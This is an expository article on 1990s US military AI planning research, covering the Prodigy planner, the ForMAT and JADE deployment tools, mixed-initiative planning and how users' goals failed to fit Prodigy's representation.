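# Goal transformations in air-campaign planning with Prodigy and ForMAT

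## The planning programme, the military task and the Prodigy planner

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that work out how to act. Such a program starts from a description of the present situation, a set of possible actions and one or more goals, and it searches for a sequence of actions that will achieve the goals. If the situation changes, the program usually looks for a new plan. In a goal transformation, the planner goes further and replaces, adds or drops a goal because the world or its resources have changed. Michael Cox and Manuela Veloso set out this idea in 1998, using air campaigns as their example and Prodigy, a planner from Carnegie Mellon University, as their program.

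The idea of goal transformations came out of a decade of military research on software that would build plans together with people. Researchers also connected Prodigy to ForMAT, a tool for planning the deployment of forces, as part of that research. Prodigy sent suggestions to a human user in that system, whereas in the 1998 work it selected the change of goal itself.

### The Planning Initiative

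ARPA (the US Department of Defense's research agency, better known as DARPA) and Rome Laboratory (an Air Force laboratory in upstate New York) ran the research programme, called the Knowledge-Based Planning and Scheduling Initiative, or the Planning Initiative for short. It grew out of a workshop in December 1989 and started in January 1990, according to *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), the final report of BBN, a contractor that built much of the programme's shared software. In *Smart Planning*, Tate (1996) counts three phases from 1989 to 1998 and puts the research funding at about $66 million.

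The sponsors wanted general tools for planning, scheduling and allocating resources, and better planning in a crisis. Cross and Owens (1995), in *The ARPA-Rome Knowledge-Based Planning and Scheduling Initiative*, describe a vision of planning cells at many sites, linked by a network and planning concurrently and continuously. Continuous planning goes on before and during execution, as the world changes.

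Universities did most of the basic research, and industrial laboratories had the job of turning the results into working software. From 1992 the programme used "technology integration experiments" to test whether programs from different laboratories worked better together than alone. Each experiment ended in a "final exam", in which the contractors measured the combined system against a baseline. Promising combinations could then go into larger "integrated feasibility demonstrations", meant to show military staffs that the technology could handle one of their problems.

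BBN describes four of these demonstrations. The first produced DART, a tool for editing and testing transport plans. The second showed SOCAP, a program from SRI International that generated military courses of action. For the third, the contractors built TARGET, which let staffs at different sites work on a shared plan. For the fourth, they used the Air Campaign Planning Tool (ACPT), an editor for air campaign plans. The programme focused on military transport for its first three or four years and turned to air campaigns later, so the force-deployment and air-campaign tools have shared origins but different purposes.

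DART was the programme's main success, and the military used it during Desert Shield, the build-up of forces before the 1991 Gulf War. BBN reports that it cut routine plan analysis from three days to one. Tate repeats a claim from a US Department of Commerce report that this one deployment repaid everything the government had spent on artificial intelligence over thirty years, but he gives no calculation to support it. DART's benefit came from speeding up work on transport schedules, so its success is not evidence for or against software that changes goals.

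### From national objectives to sorties

An air campaign plan connects a government's aims to sorties, which are single flights by individual aircraft. Political leaders set national objectives, and the theatre commander turns them into military objectives for the region. Under the American doctrine of the period, *Joint Pub 3-56.1*, the joint force commander could appoint a joint force air component commander to plan and direct air operations. This officer's staff had two main parts. One wrote the air operations plan and built the daily air tasking order, which assigns missions to flying units. The other carried out that day's order and moved missions to new times or targets when necessary.

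Kingston and Lydiard (1996), in *Multi-Perspective Models of the Air Campaign Planning Process*, report that a tasking order took 36 hours to produce and covered 24 hours. At that rate, a staff has to start on one order before it has finished the last. Their document is an intermediate draft, and officers from Checkmate, a group of air planners at the Pentagon, marked many of its details as wrong but did not dispute these figures. In a correction more useful than the original text, the officers wrote that the central task is turning the commander's guidance into strategy, and that objectives are "a tool to distill strategy into something executable".

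Planners had not always worked from objectives. The traditional method, as Valente, Gil and Swartout describe it in *INSPECT* (1997), was to list possible targets, pick some of them, and assign aircraft, crews and munitions. Nothing in this procedure made anyone ask what a target was for. A staff might destroy an enemy bridge early in the campaign and discover later that its own army needed to cross it. In the 1990s the Air Force began to investigate an alternative, the strategies-to-tasks method, in which planners break each objective into more specific ones until they reach tasks that units can perform. Valente and colleagues reproduce this chain:

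- **National goal:** maintain survival.
- **National security objective:** deter or defeat aggression.
- **National military objective:** deter or defeat large-scale, regional military aggression.
- **Campaign objective:** attain air superiority.
- **Operational objective:** suppress the enemy's ability to generate air sorties.
- **Operational task:** destroy key hardened facilities that support the airbases.
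- **Concept of operation:** F-15E squadrons with laser-guided bombs and supporting aircraft.

Each line gives a way to achieve the line above it and a reason for the line below it. A real plan branches much more, since an objective usually has several parts and one task may serve more than one objective. Valente and colleagues put the typical size at hundreds or thousands of nodes.

ACPT let planners enter this structure on a computer. *Distributed, Collaborative, Knowledge Based Air Campaign Planning* (Maybury, 1995) shows a planner building part of a course of action by selecting an action ("attack"), an effect ("disrupt") and an enemy "centre of gravity", something the enemy's strength depends on. An objective in this form is close to a goal that a planning program can use. But ACPT was only an editor that stored and displayed what people typed, and it could not work out tasks itself.

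In one of the integration experiments, SRI addressed that gap by connecting SOCAP to ACPT so that a person could enter air objectives and get back sets of tasks that would achieve them. The scenario in Bienkowski (1996), in *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development*, has two phases. In the first, allied forces respond to border raids in a limited way, by disrupting the transport that supports the enemy's troop build-up and destroying artillery within range of a demilitarized zone. They may not strike more than 200 km from the zone or within 5 km of civilian population centres. The second is a contingency plan for a substantial ground attack. The objectives now include defeating the enemy in the zone and destroying its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the protected radius around civilian centres shrinks to 2 km.

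So the goals change quite drastically between the phases, but people wrote both lists. SOCAP's job was to find tasks for whichever list it received. In the most complex test, ACPT sent it eight objectives, and SOCAP found three alternative plans for them. Unlike ACPT, which treated every objective as a separate problem, SOCAP could also detect that tasks for different objectives depend on each other. For example, an attack on the air defences around one target may also open the way to another.

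The experiment did not establish that the plans were good. Bienkowski would have preferred an automated analysis of their effectiveness, but the project lacked the resources to encode the necessary military knowledge, and no existing tool could judge the result. Instead, she had people's reactions. Two Checkmate officers watched a demonstration in March 1995. One of them, Colonel Bob Plebanek, liked the display of links between tasks but was not comfortable about handing the planning over to a "black box". The SRI team got the impression that an automatic planner would be acceptable if it kept people informed of its decisions, in military terms, and let them overrule it.

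Two officers are a small sample, but many people in the programme had come to the same view. This approach is called mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program both propose and change parts of the plan. Valente and colleagues defend it by arguing that nobody can encode all the relevant knowledge in advance in a domain this broad. People understand the context better and make better judgements about some decisions, while machines are better at the mechanical work. Information therefore has to pass in both directions, and the program must be able to take in a person's decisions and continue planning from them.

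### Force deployment

Force deployment means choosing military units and moving them to where they are needed. Aircraft, crews and supplies must be in place before anyone can fly a mission. An air campaign plan is an employment plan, which covers what forces do against the enemy. Bienkowski distinguishes this from a deployment plan, which gets forces and their equipment to their destinations in time.

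The core of a deployment plan is a database of transport requirements called the time-phased force deployment data. One record in Maybury describes a battery of Patriot air-defence missiles. It lists the battery's origin, port of embarkation and destination, and an arrival window from day 11 to day 15 of the deployment. A small plan has some 10,000 separate force requirements and a large one as many as 200,000.

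To avoid writing all that from scratch, planners reuse force modules, which are groups of units together with their transport requirements. Software can do something similar through case-based planning, which means making a new plan by retrieving an old one and adapting it. In one of the experiments that Bienkowski describes, SOCAP sent the type of operation, the location and the expected threat to a program with a library of past cases, and the program returned a suitable force. If no case matched exactly, the program could take the closest one, compute the difference and alter the force accordingly.

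Deployment and air-campaign planning are linked through their goals. When SOCAP built a full plan, it first selected combat operations and the forces to carry them out. Those choices then created deployment goals, each requiring a particular unit to reach a particular place in time. A deployment planner can check such a goal fairly easily, because the unit has either arrived or it hasn't. The goals of an air campaign are mostly conditions to be imposed on the enemy, and these vary in degree. In the experiment with ACPT, for example, the user could ask for a power station to be out of action for thirty days or to be completely destroyed.

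### How Prodigy plans

Prodigy began in the 1980s as a system for research on planning and machine learning. It has no built-in knowledge of war or any other domain, so someone must first describe the domain to it with predicates and operators. A predicate with its arguments states a fact. For example, `(unit-at battery home)` means that the battery is at the home airfield. The state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. A goal has the same form as a fact, but it is a condition that the planner must make true.

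An operator describes a type of action. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before the action can take place, and its effects are the facts that the action adds to the state or deletes from it. Operators contain variables, so a single LOAD operator covers every unit, aircraft and airfield. Here is a toy domain for moving the missile battery by air:

| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
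|---|---|---|
| LOAD unit, plane, field | `(unit-at unit field)`, `(plane-at plane field)` | adds `(inside unit plane)`; deletes `(unit-at unit field)` |
| FLY plane, from, to | `(plane-at plane from)` | adds `(plane-at plane to)`; deletes `(plane-at plane from)` |
| UNLOAD unit, plane, field | `(inside unit plane)`, `(plane-at plane field)` | adds `(unit-at unit field)`; deletes `(inside unit plane)` |

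Suppose the battery and an aircraft, plane-1, are both at the home airfield, and the goal is `(unit-at battery forward)`, where `forward` is an airfield near the front.

Prodigy works backwards from the goal, a procedure called backward chaining. It searches for an operator whose effects include the goal and finds UNLOAD. It then chooses bindings, which are the objects that replace the operator's variables: the battery, plane-1 and the forward airfield. UNLOAD has two preconditions, that the battery is inside plane-1 and that plane-1 is at the forward airfield. Neither is true yet, so both become new goals, called subgoals.

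Prodigy has to choose which of the two to pursue. Suppose it picks `(inside battery plane-1)`. LOAD has this effect, and both of its preconditions already hold when it is bound to the home airfield. Prodigy must then decide whether to apply LOAD at once or work on the remaining subgoal first. Applying an operator only updates the planner's internal picture of the world. Prodigy applies LOAD, turns to `(plane-at plane-1 forward)`, finds FLY, and applies that too. Both preconditions of UNLOAD are now true, so Prodigy applies it and the goal holds. The finished plan is LOAD, FLY, UNLOAD.

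These choices matter even in a problem this small. If Prodigy had taken the other subgoal first and applied FLY immediately, plane-1 would have left without the battery. The aircraft would then have to fly home to fetch it, which would return the search to its initial state. Prodigy checks for such loops, abandons the path, and goes back to an earlier decision to try something else. A bad binding can also make the plan longer. If a second aircraft were waiting at the forward airfield, Prodigy could choose that one and produce a four-step plan, because the aircraft would first have to fly to the home airfield. In a large domain, planning consists mostly of making such choices well, and the user can write control rules that tell Prodigy which goals, operators or bindings to select, prefer or reject.

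This kind of search records the reasons for the actions in a plan as well as the actions themselves. LOAD is in the plan because UNLOAD needs the battery to be inside the aircraft, and UNLOAD is there because it achieves the goal. The recorded reasons for a plan's decisions are called its plan rationale. They serve the same purpose for these three steps as the strategies-to-tasks chain does for an air campaign, including when something changes. If the battery turns out to be at the forward airfield already, none of the three steps is needed and the planner can drop them. Veloso's case-based version of the planner, Prodigy/Analogy, stores these reasons with its old plans, so it can repeat an old decision if the reason still applies and reconsider it otherwise.

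### Goals as fixed inputs

Prodigy chooses which goal to work on next, creates subgoals, and discards them when it backtracks, but it does not change the goals the user entered. Planning research classically assumes that the initial state, the operators and the goals are inputs, and that the planner's task is to find a sequence of operators that makes the goals true. If no aircraft can land at the forward airfield because its runway is closed, Prodigy will try whatever alternatives it has and then report failure. A human staff would ask whether the next airfield would do, or whether it still needed the battery.

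SOCAP partly supported changes to goals. Its user could add or delete goals in the plan, or change the facts about the world, in which case the program worked out and displayed the consequences for the plan. The user still had to decide whether to alter a goal. Real campaigns often require such decisions. Kingston and Lydiard wrote in their draft that the rules of engagement, which limit what forces may attack and how, are never negotiable. Checkmate's officers corrected them, saying that the rules are negotiable and change throughout the execution of a plan.

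Fixed goals still have the advantage of providing a clear test of success, since the final state either contains them or does not. A planner that can change its goals could always pass this test by lowering them until they were already true. Any system that drops the classical assumption therefore needs rules about which changes are acceptable and whether the user must approve them.

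## ForMAT and Prodigy: machine suggestions for deployment plans

ForMAT, the Force Management and Analysis Tool, was a library of old deployment plans, with tools for searching them and reusing their parts. Its users did the planning themselves, whereas Prodigy works out a plan from a description of the possible actions. Alice Mulvehill and her colleagues first built ForMAT at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, and developed it further at BBN. In the mid-1990s they began connecting it to Prodigy/Analogy, which could then make suggestions while a user built a deployment plan and kept the authority to decide which forces went where.

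### A library of force modules

ForMAT's users built plans out of force modules. *Joint Assistant for Deployment and Execution (JADE)* (Mulvehill, Hyde and Rager, 2001), the final report on a later system that contained ForMAT and Prodigy, describes a typical module as a group of combat units and their supporting units. It may also list the supplies and personnel needed to sustain the force for at least 30 days. The user gives the module an identifier and fills it with unit lines, the individual records in the deployment database. Users can also copy a module from an old plan, move lines between modules, or group several modules under a parent. In one example, four modules are grouped under a parent called NEO (noncombatant evacuation operation).

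Each stored module has labels, in the form of attributes and values, so that people can find it again. One example in the report is a module for the relief operation in Honduras after Hurricane Mitch. It has 19 unit lines for the 45th Support Group, including a helicopter company, an engineer battalion, an air ambulance unit and a laundry service. Its labels give the location, functions such as supply and transportation, and two goals, disaster relief and building a bypass.

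The military's own deployment databases had no such goal labels. Mulvehill and Caroli wrote in *JADE* (1999) that the existing databases had no explicit links to the course of action. A user could see that an engineer battalion had gone to a certain port on a certain day, but not why. Air planners who started from a list of targets had a similar problem.

To search the library, the user writes a query over the labels. Mulvehill and colleagues give the example of a planner who has to send medical support by air to hurricane victims on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The query has five parts: a humanitarian mission, a medical function, airlift, a hurricane threat, and Kauai as the destination. The user joins the parts with "and", but ForMAT returns any module that satisfies at least one. This is sensible when no module matches every part, but the results may include an airlift module with nothing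 medical in it, so someone has to sort through them.

ForMAT can also loosen the individual parts of a query. The values of some attributes form a hierarchy, and a generalized query moves up this hierarchy to find related modules. If there were no module for Kauai, for example, the search might find one for another Pacific island. This generalizes the search term but not the goal, which is still to help hurricane victims on Kauai, so the planner has to redirect any module the search finds.

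The tool could also analyse a draft plan. In JADE, the program checks constraints as the user works and turns the results into reminders. For instance, whenever the user creates a module or copies one into a plan, the program reminds them that its geography may need changing. This catches a module that is still bound for the port in its old plan. It doesn't check whether there are enough ships and aircraft to move everything in time. Planners used separate tools at US Transportation Command for that.

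### Replaying old decisions

For the missile battery, Prodigy/Analogy would store the plan LOAD, FLY, UNLOAD and the reasons for it, such as loading before flying to avoid a loop. It would also store the starting facts the plan depended on, including that the battery and plane-1 were at the same airfield. It would leave out facts about twenty other aircraft parked elsewhere.

Suppose that a radar unit now has to make the same journey, but the only available aircraft, plane-2, is at a depot. Prodigy/Analogy compares the new goal and starting facts with those of its stored cases. The battery case is a fairly good match if the radar unit takes the place of the battery and plane-2 takes the place of plane-1. The planner then goes through the old decisions and checks the reason for each:

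1. Use UNLOAD to achieve the goal. The operator still has the right effect, so the planner repeats this choice.
2. Get the unit into the aircraft before sending the aircraft forward. The reason still applies, and the planner avoids the loop without running into it again.
3. Apply LOAD immediately. This is no longer possible, because plane-2 is not at the home airfield. The planner returns to ordinary backward chaining for this one condition and adds a flight from the depot.
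4. Apply LOAD, then FLY to the forward airfield, then UNLOAD, as before.

The new plan is FLY, LOAD, FLY, UNLOAD. A program that copied only the three original steps would have tried to load the radar unit into an aircraft that wasn't there.

Prodigy/Analogy can also combine several old cases to solve one new problem. But it doesn't alter the goal, so every version of the plan has to end with the radar unit at the forward airfield.

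### Joining the two programs

*Rationale-Supported Mixed-Initiative Case-Based Planning* (Veloso, Mulvehill and Cox, 1997) calls the combined system MI-CBP, for "mixed-initiative case-based planning". ForMAT and Prodigy/Analogy exchanged messages in real time. Both programs reuse old plans, so combining them seems natural, but their libraries held quite different information. Prodigy/Analogy makes its own decisions, so it can record the reasons for them. A person who builds a plan in ForMAT makes most of the decisions in their head, and the library stores only the resulting plan.

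Veloso and colleagues dealt with this by letting the user specify objectives and link them, so that the system could capture some of the rationale and reuse it. If a force module is linked to disaster relief, for example, a program can use the link to suggest that module the next time someone plans a relief operation. Such a link still contains much less information than Prodigy's own record. It gives the purpose of sending an engineer battalion, but not why the planner preferred this battalion to another or which alternatives had already failed.

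People and programs also approached planning differently. In particular, people did not always enter goals in a form that Prodigy could use directly. Cox and Veloso (1997) list this difference among the main difficulties they met in building a mixed-initiative system, along with displaying a plan and the planning process to the user.

JADE, the Joint Assistant for Deployment and Execution, extended the combination of ForMAT and Prodigy with PARKA, a fast knowledge base from the University of Maryland, and a map onto which users could drag force modules. *ForMAT and Parka* (Rager, Hendler and Mulvehill, 1997) describes an earlier experiment that integrated PARKA with ForMAT. In JADE, a component called the Front End passed mission goals and facts about the situation from ForMAT to Prodigy and returned Prodigy's guidance to the user.

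### A session for Hurricane Mitch

JADE, a later version of MI-CBP, kept its basic arrangement, in which a person plans in ForMAT and Prodigy/Analogy gives advice. Mulvehill and colleagues describe the steps of this exchange and illustrate them with screens from the Honduras operation.

The user first supplies the mission statement. A parser, which itself works by comparison with earlier cases, extracts tasks and any preferences for particular forces. From the Honduras guidance it produces tasks such as search and rescue, humanitarian assistance and security for US forces. Each task is a predicate with two arguments, the first being Honduras and the second a row of question marks, so the planner receives an incomplete goal.

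ForMAT now has goals and some information about the situation, and the Front End passes both to Prodigy. The user can also query the library directly, and the main screen then shows a ranked list of modules from different plans. Two modules score 5, and the scores fall to 3 further down the list. The results include an amphibious group, the top module of an evacuation plan for Sri Lanka, and the 45th Support Group. The report doesn't explain the scores, but they probably reflect how many parts of the query each module satisfies.

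Prodigy then uses its information about earlier plans to send back suggestions of particular force modules or entire past plans that resemble the current mission. ForMAT adds reminders about where the forces have to go and which forces to prefer under the guidance. The user sees both in one Suggestions Window and may not be able to tell which program a given line came from.

Six suggestions are visible for Honduras. One is to change the port of arrival, the destination and their country codes to places in or near Honduras. The other five have the form "Copy, Create, or Modify an FM to address goal", where FM stands for force module and the goal is temporary bridges, a bypass, sending troops, humanitarian assistance, or disaster relief. None of these five identifies a module that would achieve its goal, so they are closer to a list of unfinished work than to a set of solutions.

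The window has four folders, labelled new, accepted, rejected and ignored. Suggestions arrive in the new folder, and the user drags each one to another folder to accept, reject or ignore it. If the user accepts a suggestion for a particular force, JADE automatically searches the retrieved modules for that force but does not add it to the plan. The search narrows the options, though Mulvehill and colleagues note that "the user still needs to make a choice."

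A user could accept a suggestion and still decide against every module it produced. Mulvehill and colleagues do not explain how rejecting a suggestion differed in effect from ignoring it, or mention any step in which the user gave a reason for a rejection. That seems like a missed opportunity in a system built around plan rationale, because a force module lacks reasons such as "we tried this battalion last time and the port couldn't handle it."

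After finding a suitable module, the user drags it to its destination on the map. JADE copies it into the new plan and issues the reminder about geography, and the user changes the ports, destinations and units as needed. The 45th Support Group appears both before and after this process. In the search results it belongs to a plan called BEL97, and another screen shows it in the Mitch plan, with Honduras as its location and relief goals among its labels. The user can save the finished plan to the library, where it becomes a case for later searches.

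### Changes to forces and changes to goals

The suggestions in this session concern the forces that serve the mission, and none would change its goals. If the library had no suitable unit for building temporary bridges, the user would be reminded that the bridge goal still needed a module. Neither account of JADE includes a suggestion to build fewer bridges, make do with the bypass, or give up on the crossing. The user had to think of such goal transformations.

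The suggestion about ports and destinations is a less obvious case. A deployment goal includes the place that a unit must reach, so changing the place replaces one goal with another. But in JADE the new location comes from the mission guidance, and the suggestion only removes what is left of the old plan. The mission was always in Honduras, so nobody has decided that Honduras is an acceptable substitute for the place in BEL97.

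JADE's connection to other software shows the same division. One version ran inside a set of planning tools from the Adaptive Course of Action (ACOA) programme, which DARPA supported and whose main military user was US Pacific Command. The tools shared their data through a central store. JADE could read forces, goals and orders from the store, but it could write only deployment data back. A deployment planner who concluded that a goal could not be met would therefore have had to tell someone, or use another tool, to get it changed for everyone else.

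Mulvehill and Caroli say that Prodigy was capable of generating the entire deployment plan, but that in JADE it could only provide suggestions. The developers thus withheld authority over both the goals and the choice of forces to meet them. After the 1995 demonstration, SRI's team thought officers wanted a planner that they could overrule. JADE was stricter, since only the user could move anything and there was no machine-made plan to overrule.

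### Did the suggestions make planners faster?

Veloso and colleagues claim that MI-CBP makes human planners more efficient by automatically suggesting similar past plans and plausible modifications. Their abstract gives no measurement to support this, such as the time people took with and without Prodigy's help. The later accounts of JADE cite the 1997 work when they explain how Prodigy plans, but they report no gain in speed from it either.

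Mulvehill and Caroli write that planners normally needed days or weeks to build the deployment data and that JADE would reduce this to about an hour. Neither they nor the final report describes a timed trial supporting that figure, with a stated number of planners, a task and a comparison. The wording also became more cautious. In 1999 JADE was described as enabling a planner to build "a force deployment plan" in less than an hour, but by 2001 the plan was described as "preliminary". Both accounts mention, in connection with ACOA, that reuse supports the rapid construction of an "80% deployment solution". The days or weeks presumably include work on the other 20%, so the two times may not refer to the same job.

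The library's small size is another reason for caution. In 1999 it held 33 deployment plans with 431 force modules and 17,169 unit lines, an average of about 520 lines per plan. Even a small military deployment plan has about 10,000 force requirements. For security reasons, the developers had filled the prototype with unclassified exercise data and hypothetical cases. An hour is quite believable for assembling a few ready-made modules of this size, but the library offers little basis for extending the claim to a large operation.

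Even if the hour had been carefully measured, it would not show that Prodigy's suggestions helped. Mulvehill and colleagues attribute JADE's speed to the rapid retrieval and reuse of old plan elements, and also to the map. ForMAT could already retrieve and copy modules without Prodigy. To isolate the effect of the suggestions, the developers would have needed to give comparable planners the same task with and without them. The ARPA-Rome programme's "final exams" would have suited such a comparison. JADE began as one of the programme's integration experiments, but its final report contains no result of that kind.

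The suggestions may still have saved some work. Planners made poor use of ForMAT's labels when they searched on their own, so the developers let an accepted suggestion start a search automatically. The developers found this successful, and users said they liked it. This is evidence that one part of the interface solved a real problem, though it doesn't show how much time anyone saved.

### JADE in exercises

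In 1999 the developers demonstrated JADE to more than a dozen organisations, including US Pacific Command, US Central Command and US Transportation Command. The planner at US Southern Command, which supplied the Hurricane Mitch data, was mainly interested in the reports JADE could produce about existing deployment plans. That use had little to do with Prodigy because the plans were already complete.

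The first operational test came in December 1999, in a Pacific Command exercise called Tempo Brave. The developers installed JADE at the command's headquarters and aboard a Navy ship, and trained a few users. When other deployment tools on the ship had a problem, a trained operator used JADE to edit the plan, and the edited plan went to Pacific Command and into the military's standard planning system. JADE evidently worked well enough to replace the other tools at short notice. The report doesn't mention how long the work took or whether the operator followed any of the suggestions.

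The Joint Expeditionary Force Experiment of 2000 (JEFX) was a more formal trial. JADE was not linked to the other systems and received information about the exercise separately. The evaluators checked a set of core capabilities, including searching for modules, linking them to the commander's objectives, and building a plan on the map with the help of suggestions. JADE satisfied the measure for each, but it could produce a detailed plan only with an adequate stock of past plans and an experienced deployment planner.

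The evaluators gave JADE a technical rating of blue, meaning it was ready for use. They rated it yellow, meaning "jury's still out", both from the warfighter's point of view and overall. Mulvehill and colleagues say the main weakness was low-level editing, which they had not developed at first because other tools already did it. The ratings are the closest thing to an independent assessment in the report. They suggest that the software worked, but don't settle whether it was useful enough for military planners to adopt.

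The distribution list has nine entries for the period from 1999 to January 2001. Three are groups within BBN, and two others are MITRE, where ForMAT originated, and the Air Force Research Laboratory, which sponsored the work. Only the entries for Pacific Command, Southern Command and JEFX clearly point to military users outside the development programme. Pacific Command planned to use JADE again in a 2001 exercise, but the software still had to meet the Defense Department's technical standards before it could be fully accepted into operational use.

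The user comments are probably the most informative part of the final report. The developers admit they overestimated the deployment-planning skills of the typical user. Novices often couldn't read the codes in the database, so ForMAT used rules to translate many of them into English. Users found ForMAT's search screen too complicated and preferred the simpler one in a tool they already knew.

Many users were also puzzled about how to reuse old plans. This is awkward for the approach, because Veloso and colleagues had started from the observation that human planners rely strongly on past experience. Planners may well do so, but remembering a similar operation is different from working out which parts of someone else's stored force module still apply. In response, the developers encouraged each group to build a library for its own kind of mission, such as the one for Pacific Command. Old modules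 in a narrower library are more likely to fit a new mission without much change. This also leaves less for Prodigy/Analogy to do, since its main strength was adapting old plans to new situations.

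## The goals human planners gave and why they did not fit Prodigy

Prodigy requires each goal to be a condition that is either true or false in the final state. Someone who knows its operators will write goals that way, but a military planner has no particular reason to. Cox and Veloso met this problem while connecting Prodigy to ForMAT, and in 1997 they described three ways in which users' goals did not fit. Users asked for actions instead of states, stated goals at different levels of abstraction, and mixed their overall aims with the steps towards them. A similar problem arose a few years later, when JADE's parser read the guidance for Honduras and produced goals that were full of question marks.

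All three can occur in a short list. Suppose someone planning the missile battery's move enters these goals:

- airlift the battery to the forward airfield;
- have an air-defence unit at the forward airfield;
- put the battery inside plane-1.

A colleague would see the list as a single job, which the plan LOAD, FLY, UNLOAD completes, but Prodigy would have trouble with every line. Cox and Veloso say that Prodigy met all three challenges in the combined system. The toy domain shows what a solution must do in each case, though the code they wrote for ForMAT may have differed in detail.

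### Actions given as goals

One of the goals in the Honduras session was "sending troops", which is an action rather than a condition to bring about. People often give instructions like this, but they don't suit backward chaining. According to *Prodigy Planning Algorithm* (Fink and Veloso, 1994), Prodigy considers only operators relevant to the goal, and an operator's effects never include actions.

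If the user's first line becomes `(airlift battery forward)`, Prodigy looks for an operator that adds this fact, finds none, and reports failure. The battery, the aircraft and both airfields are available, so this failure is not evidence that the airlift is impossible.

The obvious remedy is to translate the action into the state it normally produces:

1. Recognise that "airlift" refers to an action, and look up the operator that completes it. Here that is UNLOAD.
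2. Fill in the operator's variables from the user's words. The unit is the battery and the airfield is `forward`. The user hasn't chosen an aircraft, so that variable stays open.
3. Take the main effect of the operator, `(unit-at battery forward)`, and make it the goal.
4. Plan as usual.

The third step requires some judgement because an operator can have several effects. LOAD puts the battery inside an aircraft and also removes it from the airfield. A user who says "load the battery" almost certainly wants it inside the aircraft, but the operator definition lists both effects without ranking them, so someone has to mark the one people normally use the operator to achieve.

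Translation can also discard part of what the user meant. If the domain had a DRIVE operator for moving units by road, Prodigy could satisfy `(unit-at battery forward)` by driving the battery there, even though the user asked for an airlift. The user may have said "airlift" only out of habit and be happy with either, or may have chosen it for a reason missing from Prodigy's input, such as a mined road.

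A stricter remedy is to add a new effect, `(airlifted unit field)`, to UNLOAD and make `(airlifted battery forward)` the goal. DRIVE doesn't have this effect, so Prodigy has to use an aircraft. This respects the user's choice but prevents Prodigy from finding a better method. The right version depends on why the user mentioned the action, which can't be determined from the goal alone.

### Goals at different levels of abstraction

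The Honduras suggestions included both "disaster relief" and "temporary bridges". A planner could start choosing engineers for the bridges almost immediately, but disaster relief could mean bridges, medical teams, food or all of these. Neither goal is badly stated. Commanders often leave details open on purpose so that their staff can decide how to meet the aim.

In the battery example, the second line specifies an air-defence unit but not which one. Suppose the software writes this as `(unit-at air-defence-unit forward)` and Prodigy treats `air-defence-unit` as the name of a particular unit. Prodigy selects UNLOAD, then LOAD, which requires the unit to be at some airfield. No such unit exists, so it isn't at any airfield. Only UNLOAD could put it at one, so Prodigy tries UNLOAD again with a different aircraft or airfield. Its loop checks will eventually stop this, but with twenty aircraft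 it may try a great many combinations first.

The remedy is to replace the class with a variable. The goal then becomes: there is some unit *u* such that *u* is an air-defence unit and `(unit-at u forward)` is true. Prodigy already handles variables when it chooses an aircraft for an operator, and it can treat *u* in much the same way:

1. Find the units that belong to the class, such as the battery at the home airfield and a second battery at the depot.
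2. If one of them is already at the forward airfield, stop, because the goal is true.
3. Otherwise, choose one and plan to move it.
4. If that fails, return to the choice of unit and try another.

This flexibility makes the search larger. With three suitable units and two aircraft, Prodigy may have to consider six pairings, compared with two for a single battery. A control rule could reduce the work by preferring a unit already at the same airfield as an aircraft.

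Some abstract goals are harder to handle. The user might ask for the forward airfield to be "protected from air attack" without naming a unit. No operator produces protection directly, so choosing a value for a variable won't help. The domain needs an inference rule, which derives one fact from others without any action. The rule could state that an airfield is protected if an air-defence unit is there. Prodigy can then work backwards from `(protected forward)` through the rule to the goal of moving such a unit, and then to UNLOAD.

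But somebody has to write the rule, which means making a military judgement about whether one battery is enough or whether a fighter patrol counts. The strategies-to-tasks chain contains many such judgements, including the link from attaining air superiority to suppressing enemy sorties. If the rule is too loose, Prodigy will report success while the airfield remains exposed, and the user may never learn which definition of protection the program applied.

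The user starts with a broad goal, and Prodigy has to work down to one that its operators can achieve. ForMAT's generalized queries moved in the opposite direction, up a hierarchy.

### Aims mixed with steps

Human planners often list an operation's purpose and some of its steps together. For example, the temporary bridges in Honduras may have been part of the disaster relief rather than a separate aim. Prodigy does not distinguish purposes from steps, and treats all the goals a user enters as conditions that must hold together at the end of the plan.

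This can make a simple problem impossible. Suppose a user gives the goals `(unit-at battery forward)` and `(inside battery plane-1)`, meaning by the second only that the battery should travel in plane-1. Prodigy starts with the second goal and applies LOAD. For the first goal it applies FLY and UNLOAD, and UNLOAD deletes the fact that the battery is inside plane-1. Loading the battery again deletes `(unit-at battery forward)` and returns Prodigy to the state before unloading, so the loop check rejects this path. No other order works either, because in this domain the battery can't be inside the aircraft and at the airfield at the same time.

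Other mixed lists have solutions but lead to wasteful plans. Suppose the goals are `(plane-at plane-1 forward)` and `(unit-at battery forward)`, and a second aircraft, plane-2, is also at the home airfield. Prodigy may start with the first goal and send plane-1 forward empty. It can then load the battery into plane-2, fly plane-2 forward and unload the battery. This plan achieves both goals, but it takes four steps and uses two aircraft for a job that needs only one.

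To avoid this, the planner has to recognise that one goal may be a step towards the other:

1. Compare each goal on the list with the preconditions of operators that could achieve the other goals. `(plane-at plane-1 forward)` is a precondition of UNLOAD when plane-1 carries the battery, and UNLOAD achieves `(unit-at battery forward)`.
2. Postpone the aircraft goal and work on the battery first. The user can express this preference as a control rule.
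3. When UNLOAD needs an aircraft, choose plane-1, because the user has already mentioned it.
4. Once LOAD, FLY, UNLOAD is complete, check the postponed goal. Plane-1 is at the forward airfield, so there is nothing left to do.

For `(inside battery plane-1)`, the planner needs more than reordering. It also has to allow a step to be true during the plan and false at the end. That changes the test of success, and it is safe only if the condition really is a step. If the user wanted the battery to stay aboard for an onward journey, UNLOAD would be a mistake.

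The links between objectives that Veloso and colleagues built into MI-CBP could settle some of these cases. If a user has linked the bridges to disaster relief, a program can use that link to determine which one serves the other.

A subgoal from the user can even make planning easier. If twenty aircraft are available and the user specifies plane-1, Prodigy does not have to consider the other nineteen. Cox and Veloso thought that unexpected goals offered an automatic planner opportunities as well as difficulties, and this seems a good example of an opportunity, provided the user had a sensible reason for choosing plane-1.

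### Showing people what the planner did

Prodigy represented a plan as goals, operators and bindings, while a ForMAT user saw force modules and unit lines, so the two divided the same deployment differently. *Supporting Combined Human and Machine Planning* (Cox and Veloso, 1997) proposes planning by analogy as a way to connect the two. Cox and Veloso hoped that people and programs together would produce better plans than either could alone, but they present this as an ideal, not a result.

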